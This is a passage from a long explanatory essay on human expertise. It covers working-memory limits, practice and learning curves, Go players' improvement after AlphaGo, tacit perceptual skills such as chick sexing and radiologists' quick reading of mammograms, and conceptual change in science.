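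Halford went further in the university's announcement, saying that people would not be able to understand the world if it were five-dimensional. But mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with five or more dimensions by working in stages with equations, even if nobody could picture such a world.

### The man who could repeat 79 digits

If practice could enlarge working memory, the limit of four would matter less. The best-known attempt to enlarge it began in 1978 with a volunteer called S.F., who could at first repeat about seven digits. An experimenter read out one digit per second, and the next list was one digit longer if S.F. repeated the list correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake (Chase and Ericsson, 1982, *Skill and Working Memory*). *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that he reached 79 digits after more than 230 hours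 of practice. His record by the end of the two-year experiment was 82.

S.F. was a long-distance runner and turned many groups of digits into running times. He could remember 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He also built what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, an arrangement in long-term memory that recorded the order of the groups, and he became faster at storing and retrieving them. A second volunteer, D.D., learned S.F.'s system and reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, so the method did not depend on an unusual brain.

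But S.F.'s span for letters stayed ordinary. If practice had enlarged his working memory, he should have remembered more letters too. He had learned to recode digits as running times, which didn't work for letters. Another training study, *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, shows how much such methods depend on what a person already knows. One participant learned to turn digits into historical dates and repeated 90 digits, but the researchers used only digits that matched dates the participant knew.

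Chase and Ericsson concluded that experts can use part of their long-term memory as if it were working memory. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch developed the idea in 1995 and called it long-term working memory. As Cowan explains, a person marks something in long-term memory as relevant to the current situation and can then find it again quickly. Someone who has forgotten the third fruit on a shopping list may remember it by thinking about which fruit they usually buy with apples and bananas. Similarly, an expert solving a problem can set aside a partial result and retrieve it when needed.

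This makes working in stages much easier, but it does not show that experts can relate more variables at once. S.F. could recall a list of 79 digits one small group at a time, without relating the third digit to the seventieth, so the list demanded no more of him at any one moment than a short list did.

What experts hold in mind also depends on their concepts. Chase and Ericsson describe an experiment with go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. In go, players try to surround the opponent's stones, and in gomoku they try to get five in a row. Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev taught people both games and showed them the same arrangement twice, turning it and swapping the colours between showings so that they would not recognize it. When people thought they were looking at a go position, they remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in go as of those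 that mattered in gomoku. When they thought it was gomoku, the advantage was reversed.

### Notation as outside memory

Most people do not have S.F.'s patience, but they can write things down. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people need some outside memory for any calculation of more than a few steps. It gives the example of someone adding long numbers on paper. The rules of addition fit easily in the person's head, while the partial sums go on the page. Cowan mentions that people can also learn to use their fingers to hold some of the digits in a memory task.

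Besides storing results, good notation makes the relations hidden inside chunks easier to recover. A physicist can write *a* for acceleration and use it as a single symbol, with its definition in terms of velocity and time one line above. The physicist can glance at the definition instead of having to remember it. A page of algebra can connect dozens of variables in this way.

However, a person still has to relate the symbols on the page to one another. The participants in the 2005 experiment had a graph and a description in front of them and still failed with five variables. People who know which steps to take can use paper to work through a relation of almost any size and check the result, but they may still not understand the relation as a whole.

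### What a learner with a larger working memory might do

A machine need not have the same limit. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), researchers had to impose one to make a language model remember as people do. They gave it a memory with four slots, told it to put only one chunk in each, and then took away the original text. They also told it not to pack a long run of items into one slot and to accept that it would lose whatever didn't fit.

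A machine's working memory can be fairly easy to enlarge. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes a working memory in which one long list of numbers, called a vector, stores several items on top of one another. It assumes that a vector of 10,000 numbers can hold about ten items. Capacity grows almost in proportion to length, so a vector of 100,000 numbers might hold about a hundred.

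Relating more variables can be much more expensive. In one kind of neural network that Halford and colleagues analyze, each variable takes *n* units to represent, and a relation among *k* variables takes about

*n*^(*k*+1) units.

With *n* = 10, the network needs 100,000 units to handle four variables, a million for five, and a hundred billion for ten. Other designs may need fewer units. But if brains work anything like this network, this rapid growth would help explain why people can handle only about four variables, and a machine with a thousand times as many units would gain only three more.

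Holding even a few more variables in mind at once could make a difference. Halford and colleagues give the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", which most people find nearly impossible to follow because they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. A learner with a somewhat larger working memory might read it without difficulty, and might also grasp a five-way interaction directly. Suppose the right dose of a drug depends on age, weight, kidney function and a second drug, and each of these changes the effect of the others. A doctor would hold most of them fixed, look at one or two, and then repeat this for other patients. The learner could consider them all together and notice a pattern that no pair of variables shows. To explain the pattern to the doctor, it would have to group the variables into chunks or go through them in stages, which it had not needed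 to do itself.

Chunks might still be useful to someone with a larger working memory, though. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, simulated brain circuits that store and retrieve items. They gave their networks up to four coloured bars, each at a different angle, and then asked for the colour of the bar at a particular angle. Some networks could merge similar colours into one slot, which saved space but made the colours less exact. Even with four slots for four bars, when merging was unnecessary, the networks that could merge made fewer errors.

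Soni and Frank compared a network that had two slots and could merge colours with one that had eight slots and could not. The smaller network gave more precise answers, although it guessed slightly more often. The larger one had trouble learning which slot to use. It read from about 2.5 slots at a time on average, so it mixed up colours. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller network because it leaves out trials with no answer, which made up about 24% of the smaller network's trials and 12% of the larger one's. Merging two shades of green is also much simpler than forming a concept such as velocity. Still, the simulation gives a reason to expect that a learner with plenty of working memory would keep forming chunks, because it would have to learn to manage the extra space.

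## Whether experts keep improving over decades

Most experts improve more slowly as the decades pass, and in some fields they seem to stop improving, though not always because they have reached the limit of what a human brain can do. A chess master may know tens of thousands of chunks after ten or fifteen years of study. If learning continued at that pace, players with forty years of experience would be far ahead of those with fifteen.

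### The power law of practice

People who repeat a task get faster quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists have found this pattern in short laboratory tasks and in workers who had rolled cigars for up to seven years. They often describe it with a formula called the power law of practice:

*T* = *A* + *B* × *N*^(−α)

*T* is the time the task takes after *N* hours of practice. *A* is the time that no practice can remove, such as the time it takes to move a hand. *B* is the time that further practice can remove after the first hour, and α determines how quickly that part shrinks.

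Suppose *A* is zero, α is 0.4, and the task takes 100 seconds after one hour of practice. Each doubling of practice then multiplies the time by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, which is a cut of about 24%. Going from 100 to 200 hours reduces the time from 15.8 seconds to 12, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduces it from 2.5 seconds to 1.9. Someone who practices 1,000 hours a year needs ten years for that second doubling and another twenty for the next one. Under this formula an expert never stops improving, but the improvement soon becomes too slow to notice.

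The formula describes speed, and psychologists use similar ones for accuracy and chess ratings. None measures whether a person has formed a new concept. A typist can become twice as fast without any new idea about typing, and a physics student who has just understood a new concept may solve problems more slowly for a while.

### Why individual learners do not follow the average

The main alternative to the power law is an exponential curve, in which a learner closes the same share of the remaining gap every year. Gaschler, Progscha and colleagues (2014), in *Playing off the curve*, give the example of a chess player who starts at a rating of 1,000 and gains 20% of the remaining distance to 1,500 each year. The player gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second. After ten years only 54 points are left, and after twenty years six. An exponential learner therefore reaches a plateau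 within a normal career.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that much of the power law's good fit comes from averaging across people. When they fitted curves to each person separately, the exponential curve fitted better in 33 of 40 data sets. Suppose two people both start at 100 seconds on a task, and each hour of practice cuts one person's time by half and the other's by 10%. Their average time falls by 30% in the first hour but by only 12% in the sixth, because the faster learner has almost nothing left to gain. Improvement in the average slows much as it would under a power law, although each person improves by a constant percentage. In a later comparison, *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues found that a delayed exponential curve, which allows for a slow start, fitted best for a clear majority of the tasks.

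Real careers are less regular than any of these curves. Gaschler and colleagues studied 1,383 German chess players who entered tournaments between the ages of 6 and 20 and competed for at least ten years. The exponential curve fitted the first five years better than the power law for 88% of the players and predicted later ratings better for 62%. Both formulas predict that players gain most at the beginning, but only the third of players with the largest early gains followed that pattern. The third with the smallest early gains lost a few points at first, then later improved but did not fully catch up. Young players entered few tournaments in their first years, but that does not fully explain the slow start, because they also gained less from each game.

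Some learners improve in steps. Destefano and Gray show an average learning curve for nine players that resembles none of their individual curves. In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt (2017) reanalyzed two classic studies of individuals and found plateaus and dips that led to sudden improvements. They suggest that people may be inventing new methods at such times. For example, someone who types with two fingers gets slower when they switch to ten and later passes their old speed. Stress, motivation and the time of day also affect performance, so not every dip means a person is trying a new method. But if some do, a long plateau can end when the learner finds a better method, and a curve fitted to the plateau would not predict the improvement.

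### How much hours of practice explain

In 1993, Anders Ericsson, who had trained the digit-memorizer S.F., and two colleagues proposed that expert performance largely reflects deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed to improve it. The best violinists they studied estimated that they had practiced for an average of more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 for the good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group. The writer Malcolm Gladwell later popularized the finding as the "10,000-hour rule".

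*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of deliberate practice. Nearly all the results linked more practice to better performance, but the average correlation was only 0.35. Squaring this shows that practice accounted for 12% of the variance in performance (roughly, the differences between people), though the share varied widely between fields.

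| Field | Share of variance explained by practice | Number of results | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | less than 1% | 7 | 321 |

The figure for professions is the least certain because it comes from so few people. The results also depended on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 20% of the variance when they interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when people or computers kept a log. Successful people may overestimate how much they used to practice.

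Even exact figures would not measure how much any one person gains from practice. If all surgeons trained for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although nobody could operate without it.

Chess gives a better idea of what long practice does for individuals. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expertise*, Gobet summarizes his research with Guillermo Campitelli on 104 Argentinian players. Those who became masters needed 11,053 hours of practice on average, but the fastest needed 3,016 and the slowest 23,608. Some players practiced for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. After three years of serious play, the future masters were already ahead of players who would end up one class lower, despite having practiced no more than them. The weaker group then improved little despite a great deal of further practice, so a lack of hours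 cannot explain their plateau.

Yet people who reach the very top are often not the fastest at the start. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers. Chess players who had ranked among the world's top three peaked 48 rating points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had been 62 points behind. Nobel laureates' early publications had less impact than those of nominees who never won. Laureates had also worked in a wider range of fields than winners of national awards. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, the more successful works tended to come from composers who had written more overall but fewer operas in the same genre.

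These results suggest that varied experience can help more than additional hours of the same kind, but the chess comparison involves only 24 players. Studying only people who reached the top can also create a misleading pattern, because someone who was relatively weak at 14 and still got there probably had other strengths, while an early star could get there without them. Güllich and colleagues argue that a limited range of performance would not turn a positive relationship into a negative one, but selecting only those who reached the top can. In the wider population, early success still predicts later success. Athletes who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as others to reach senior ones.

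### Chess players and doctors over a whole career

*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared the moves in more than 24,000 professional chess games from 1890 to 2014 with the best moves found by a chess program. Players improved sharply until their early twenties, peaked at about 35 and then declined, according to the journal's press release on Scimex. The true decline is probably steeper, because professionals stop entering tournaments when they are no longer good enough (LMU, *Better than our predecessors*, 2020), so the older players in the data are the ones who could still compete.

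Age and experience increase together, so we cannot tell from this curve alone why players stop improving at about 35. They may have little left to learn, or ageing may cancel out what they learn. But players born later performed better at the same age, so earlier players had not reached the limit of human ability when they peaked. Strittmatter and colleagues think later players had gained more experience, perhaps through better training and digital technology. Performance rose throughout the twentieth century, and faster from the 1990s, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit our cognitive peak* (2020).

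Experience seems to help doctors even less. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) examined research on how doctors' knowledge and quality of care relate to their age or years in practice. More than half of the 62 articles suggested that performance got worse, according to *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Ling, 2005). In 15 studies, doctors who had practiced longer were less likely to follow standards for diagnostic and screening tests.

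This does not prove that individual doctors get worse, because older doctors trained under older standards, and some may have stayed the same while the standards changed. Choudhry and colleagues also acknowledge that hard-to-measure skills, such as judgment, might improve with age, according to American Medical News (2005). But if experience alone made doctors steadily better, more of the studies should have found improvement.

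### What happened to Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied how professionals played before and after this match. They collected more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 of each game. For each one, KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, picked the move it rated best and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move actually played. The player's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player scored 97.

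The scores changed little for 66 years. They rose after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017, and *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used a similar measure and found that winners' moves were closer to the program's standard than losers' moves, with average gaps of 3.43 and 3.88. The difference is small, but it shows that the measure is related to winning against people and does not only reward players for imitating a machine.

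Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in earlier records. After 2016, players made these new moves earlier in the game. Before then, new moves had scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and new moves by about 1.1, so the difference almost disappeared.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorizing the programs' moves, but the scores also rose when the researchers left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. This test is inconclusive because players might have memorized the second choice. The improvement in moves 21 to 50 is better evidence, since 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players must have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions. The study does not show whether they learned new concepts, judged positions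 better with the old ones, or became more willing to play moves that tradition discouraged. Researchers have since looked for new concepts more directly in the chess program AlphaZero.

### Four reasons why experts stop improving

Experts may stop improving because of ageing, poor feedback, lack of a reason to improve, or lack of new ideas. Many people plateau long before they are old, as the weaker Argentinian players did. A brain-like AGI would not age, so it could keep practicing long after a human career would end. How much it would gain depends on the learning curve. In the power-law example, increasing practice from 10,000 hours to a million (a thousand years at 1,000 hours a year) would cut the time from 2.5 seconds to 0.4. On the exponential curve, almost all the improvement would come in the first few decades.

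The Incidental Economist's *Why skills plateau* points out that doctors often find out much later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right. Surgeons and people who read X-rays can get faster feedback. A learner that doesn't age could wait thirty years to see how a patient fared, but waiting would not help if nobody recorded the outcome.

Other people stop improving because they are already good enough. The Marginalian (2013) describes an "OK plateau", which people reach when a skill has become automatic and they no longer pay attention to it. Robert Fletcher, who helped review doctors' experience, told American Medical News that older doctors easily feel they are doing the right thing because their patients like their confidence. A machine might also stop improving if nothing rewarded it for doing better than "good enough", but its designers could change its goals.

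Although the Go professionals had rivals, prize money and years of full-time study, their opening play improved little for 66 years. They seem to have lacked new ideas. They also had poor feedback, because they knew who had won but often not which move had lost the game. The programs gave them both new moves to try and a score for every move, so the study does not show which helped more.

A learner that does not age could also run out of ideas, but it might find new ones without a teacher. Go programs have found new ideas by playing against themselves, which works because the rules determine who won and the next game can start immediately. In medicine, such a learner would have to try its new ideas on patients and wait for the results.

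## Perceptual skills that experts cannot put into words

Chess masters almost never mention the small groups of pieces they see, and experts in many other fields also know things they cannot say. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowing in the 1950s, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He meant this to include non-experts. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

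Experts may be unable to explain a judgment because they have never worked out which cue they rely on, even though it is easy to describe. In other cases, no one may have found a way to describe the cue. Experts may not notice the difference, since the answer just seems to appear. The difference matters a great deal to outsiders, who might learn an easily described cue in a minute.

### Telling male chicks from female ones

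Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching so that they don't spend money feeding birds that will never lay. The obvious differences between the sexes, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear. In the late 1920s, specialists in Japan found a way to tell male and female chicks apart just after hatching. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, looks at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead for about half a second, and drops the chick into one of two trays. Good sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right.

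Philosophers and psychologists often use chick sexers as an example of tacit knowledge. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) reports that the sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* quotes one sexer's memory of a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that much of the skill can be described simply. Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied perception, had looked at a page of 18 photographs of chicks' vents on and off for almost twenty years without seeing how the males differed from the females. He and Margaret Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulges outwards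 in males and is flat or curves inwards in females. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

In a test of the cue, 36 students and faculty members with no experience sorted the 18 photographs. Some of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained how to find the bead. The sheet compared the male's bead to a ball or a watermelon and said that the female's was flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. People who sorted the photographs twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%, so practice does not explain the improvement. Five professional sexers scored 72% on the same photographs.

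The photographs left out much of the job, so the novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. None of the novices had to handle a live chick, which is a skill of its own. A professional can also squeeze an unclear bead and watch its shape change. In one photograph the camera angle made an inward-curving bead look like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. The photographs also came from a study of rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%.

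The professionals could also describe more of their skill than the legend suggests. Some already called males "round" and females "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having an expert check the results. They reported reaching 95% accuracy in about two and a half months and their best performance after two to six years. Much of the later learning involved rare types whose beads don't show the usual difference. One sexer had learned 45 types for each sex. Hatcheries demanded up to 99% accuracy, so sexers had to learn these rare types, and the one-minute lesson would not have been enough. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could have shortened the training, since beginners could compare them side by side without waiting for one to turn up.

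### What radiologists see in half a second

No one has an equally simple description of what some radiologists notice in a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A researcher told WBUR (2016) that radiologists often say, "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Psychologists call such a quick overall impression the gist. Everyone can get the gist of an everyday scene. *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes* reports that people can tell natural scenes from man-made ones after only 16 milliseconds.

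In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Karla Evans and her colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for a quarter of a second to two seconds. The radiologists could tell normal images from abnormal ones better than chance, while people without medical training could not. But when the radiologists tried to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance.

Researchers often measure this kind of ability with a number called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A radiologist who called every mammogram abnormal would catch every cancer, so it is not enough to count the cancers a person catches. The formula also takes false alarms into account:

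d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that the radiologist calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images they call abnormal. The function *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a radiologist has 70% hits and 40% false alarms. Then *z*(70%) is 0.524 and *z*(40%) is −0.253, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.78. A more cautious radiologist with 50% hits and 22% false alarms would have almost the same d′. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. If half the images are abnormal, a d′ of 1 means about 69% correct answers for a person who doesn't favour either answer.

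In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood and colleagues tried to find out what the radiologists were responding to. In one experiment, radiologists saw a single breast for half a second and had a d′ of 1.16, but could not say where the abnormality was. They also had a d′ of 0.59 for the opposite breast of women with cancer, which showed no visible sign of the disease, so they could not have caught a lucky glimpse of a tumour there.

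Radiologists know that a difference between the two breasts can be a sign of cancer, but they could not have used this to judge one breast alone. Dense breast tissue is a known risk factor, but other radiologists' ratings of density had almost no correlation with the ratings of abnormality. However, density alone could have produced a score about as high as the one for the opposite breast, and Evans and colleagues accept that a larger experiment might find a connection.

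The fine texture of the tissue seems to matter most. When the researchers removed the coarse light and dark areas and kept the fine detail, d′ was 0.97, about as high as for the complete images. When they kept only the coarse areas, it fell to 0.26. Even small patches without a tumour, covering about an eighth of a breast, gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40, whether they came from the breast with cancer or the opposite one. If eight such patches gave independent evidence, d′ for the whole breast would be √8 times as high, or about 0.9 to 1.1. The whole opposite breast gave only 0.59, so the patches probably contain much of the same information.

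### Mammograms from before the cancer was visible

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested whether radiologists could sense a cancer before it became visible. They showed 23 breast specialists 200 images for half a second each. The images included mammograms taken two years before women were diagnosed with cancer. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a radiologist rates a random image from the cancer group as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table converts the AUC to d′, assuming the ratings follow bell curves of equal width.

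| Images compared with normal mammograms | Median AUC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Breast with visible cancer | 0.813 | 1.26 |
| Opposite breast | 0.648 | 0.54 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with signs that radiologists had missed | 0.642 | 0.51 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with no visible signs | 0.555 | 0.20 |

The result for images with no visible signs is real but very small. Given images from one woman who will be diagnosed in two years and one who will not, the median radiologist would rate the first higher about 55 or 56 times in 100. Of the 23 specialists, 20 scored above 0.5, the level expected from chance, but several were so close to it that luck could explain their scores, and the best reached only 0.674. The group's result held up after the researchers left out the two images that looked most suspicious, so it did not depend on one or two strange images.

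A first impression would be a poor way to screen women. About three in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. A radiologist whose first impressions caught 70% of cancers and wrongly flagged 40% of healthy women would recall two of those three, along with about 400 healthy women. Brennan and colleagues suggest using the impression as an additional warning instead. If a mammogram looks abnormal at first but a full examination finds nothing, a second radiologist could check it.

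Looking longer does not seem to strengthen the impression. Raat, Farr and colleagues compared half-second views with unlimited viewing in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) and found no consistent difference. The signal was again weak, though radiologists did better than untrained people. Yee reports in *Radiologists 'get the gist' of cancer in breast images* that radiologists in another study by Evans's team detected the signal up to three years before visible signs appeared.

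Computer programs provide separate evidence that mammograms contain early information about cancer. Diagnostics World News (2026) reports that the median risk score an AI system gave to women who later had cancer rose from 2.1 to 6.6 over about six years, while the scores of women without cancer stayed around 2. One of the researchers described the signals as invisible to the human eye. The radiologists' results suggest that people may be able to see a little of this information, but the program could be using different features.

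### What trained attention misses

Training teaches people what to look for and may also teach them what to ignore. In a 2013 study, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to some of the scans, and only four of the radiologists noticed it.

The study shows that experts can miss something conspicuous when they are looking for something else. People often cite it as an example of a drawback of expertise, but none of the untrained participants noticed the gorilla either, so it does not show that training made the experts worse at noticing it.

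*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) provides better evidence that expertise has a drawback. Robson and Tangen asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of fingerprints matched, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. For half of each group, the gorilla was small and near the edge of a print. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, which is not a reliable difference. For the other half, the gorilla covered almost the whole print and looked like thicker ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed it but only two of 20 analysts did, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair.

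A finger leaves thicker ridges when it presses harder, so analysts learn to disregard thickness when they compare prints. This probably helped them match prints in Robson and Tangen's study, where they got 93% right, compared with 69% for the novices. The evidence that expertise also made them more likely to miss a gorilla in a print is still limited. The analysts were about 20 years older on average, and the difference between the groups was not significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before anyone asked. Similar failures can harm patients. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* points out that radiologists who notice one abnormality can become less likely to notice another in the same image.

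### Pigeons that learned to recognize cancer

Some of a radiologist's visual skill may not depend on knowledge about cancer. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues trained pigeons to sort microscope images of breast tissue. A pigeon pecked one coloured button for cancer and another for harmless tissue, and got food if it was right. After 15 days the birds chose correctly about 85% of the time.

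The pigeons could have memorized the images, since each bird trained on only 24 at a time. The researchers therefore tested them on new ones, giving food for either answer so that the birds could not learn from the test. The pigeons got 85% of the new images right and 87% of the familiar ones. The cancer samples tended to be darker, so the researchers trained other pigeons on images with a single colour and similar brightness. These pigeons did worse on new images than birds trained on full-colour images, but still better than chance, so they must have learned something about the shapes or textures in the tissue.

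The pigeons also learned to detect tiny calcium deposits in mammograms, which can be a sign of cancer. They were right about 72% of the time on new images. But they failed to learn to judge whether a larger mass was cancerous. After 80 days of training, two of the four birds got about 80% of the familiar images right and the other two about 60%, but all four were at chance on new images. They had memorized the pictures without learning what distinguished cancerous masses from benign ones. Each bird saw only 20 training images, and the task is hard even for radiologists, so the failure does not show that pigeons cannot learn it.

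The birds' success shows that an animal can learn part of a pathologist's skill from examples and rewards, without knowing what a cell or a disease is. Pathologists may use different cues, though. The researchers had also chosen fairly clear examples, while a pathologist has to deal with unusual cases too and work out what they mean for the patient.

### When a tacit cue counts as a concept

The pigeons could sort new images of tissue, which is one thing a concept lets a person do. A pathologist can also use the concept of cancer to predict that the disease may spread, or to work out why a treatment failed. The experiment gave no evidence that pigeons could do either.

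Radiologists' first impressions are a less clear case. They help to sort images and, very slightly, to predict who will become ill. A radiologist can also reason with the impression, for instance by thinking "this looks bad, but I can't find anything, so I should ask a colleague". "Looks bad" can therefore be a concept even by Shea's strict standard, which requires that a person can combine a concept with others in conscious thought. The texture that prompts the impression does not meet that standard, because the radiologist cannot think about it separately or ask whether it would matter in another organ.

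A cue can become a concept when somebody describes it. A chick sexer who only has a feeling that a chick is male can do little except trust that feeling or look again. But someone who knows that the shape of the bead indicates the chick's sex can draw the shape, teach it, and suspect that an odd camera angle has made a female look male in a photograph.

### How an outsider can find the cue

An outside investigator can sometimes discover what an expert cannot say. Biederman and Shiffrar did it in four steps:

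1. They asked an expert where to look.
2. They looked there for a difference and checked it with the expert.
3. They taught the difference to novices.
4. They compared the novices' mistakes with those of the professionals.

Comparing mistakes is important because novices might reach a score similar to the professionals' by using a different cue. Before the lesson, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph was 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, so the novices and professionals found mostly the same photographs hard. The sample was small, but the result is good evidence that the shape of the bead explains much of how the professionals judged the photographs.

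The first step does not work for the gist of a mammogram, because radiologists have no specific place to point to. Researchers can still change the images and see how radiologists' judgments are affected, as Evans and her colleagues did when they removed the fine detail. They can also look for measurements that predict what radiologists will say. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that features of the whole image, including its texture, can do this.

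Such measurements can predict a radiologist's impression without telling a person what to look for. The conference abstract *What Makes up the Gist of Abnormality in Mammograms?* acknowledges that it is hard to tell which textures the most important measurements correspond to. The researchers therefore created artificial mammograms that exaggerate those measurements. If people could see the difference in these images and then learn to find it in real ones, the cue would no longer be tacit. Teaching people cues that a machine has discovered poses a similar problem.

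Some cues may have no short description. Biederman and Shiffrar point out that two categories may not differ in any single feature, in which case people have to compare each case with remembered examples or weigh several features together. They add that even a rule combining two unrelated features is extremely hard to learn by eye. If the gist of a mammogram depends on many weak differences in texture, an investigator might be able to list them all, but a student would still have to look at thousands of mammograms to learn to see them.

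## How learning science changes a person's concepts

Physics students often have to give up ideas about force, heat and motion that have served them well since childhood, whereas a student who learns to spot cancer in a mammogram doesn't have to give up any earlier ideas about mammograms. Psychologists therefore distinguish conceptual change from enrichment. Enrichment adds facts that a person can state with the concepts they already have, such as the habits of an unfamiliar animal. Conceptual change replaces or reorganizes the concepts themselves. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) gives the example of learning that an object's weight depends on its relation to other things and not on the object alone.

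Some scientific discoveries only add to what people know, but others require them to change their concepts. Shtulman (2014), in *Science v. Intuition*, contrasts the discovery of Neptune with the idea that the Earth goes round the sun. Astronomers in 1846 could add Neptune to their list of planets, whereas Copernicus's readers had to change what they meant by "planet", a word that had covered the sun and the moon but not the Earth.

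### Kuhn and incommensurable theories

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made such changes of meaning central to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions, and that a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. He called the theories before and after a revolution incommensurable, meaning that the central terms of one have no exact translation into the other. One of his examples is mass. In Newton's physics the total mass never changes, while in Einstein's mass can turn into energy. The two theories predict nearly the same measurements at low speeds, but Kuhn held that even then they use different concepts.

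Heat and temperature make a simpler example. A kilogram of water at 80 °C mixed with a kilogram at 0 °C gives two kilograms at 40 °C, as someone with a single concept of hotness would expect. But if the cold kilogram is ice, the result is two kilograms of water at about 0 °C, and 80 degrees of hotness seem to have vanished. In the 18th century the Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained such results by separating the amount of heat from the temperature. In modern units, a kilogram of water gives off about 4.19 kilojoules for each degree it cools, so the warm water gives off

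80 × 4.19 ≈ 335 kilojoules.

Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334. The ice absorbs nearly all of the heat without getting any warmer.

Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued in 1983 that the scientists who experimented with thermometers in 17th-century Florence had one concept where Joseph Black later had two, heat and temperature. If so, neither word correctly translates what the Florentine scientists meant.

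The philosophers Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam objected that historians who call an old theory untranslatable then explain it in modern English. Kuhn replied that people can learn a language without being able to translate it. A historian can learn to think with the Florentines' concept and teach it to readers through examples, even though no modern word matches it. This is a good reply, but it means that people can learn incommensurable concepts. Incommensurability explains why an outsider can't get a new concept from a short definition in familiar words, but it gives no reason to think that the outsider could never learn it.

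### What physics students learn, and what they don't

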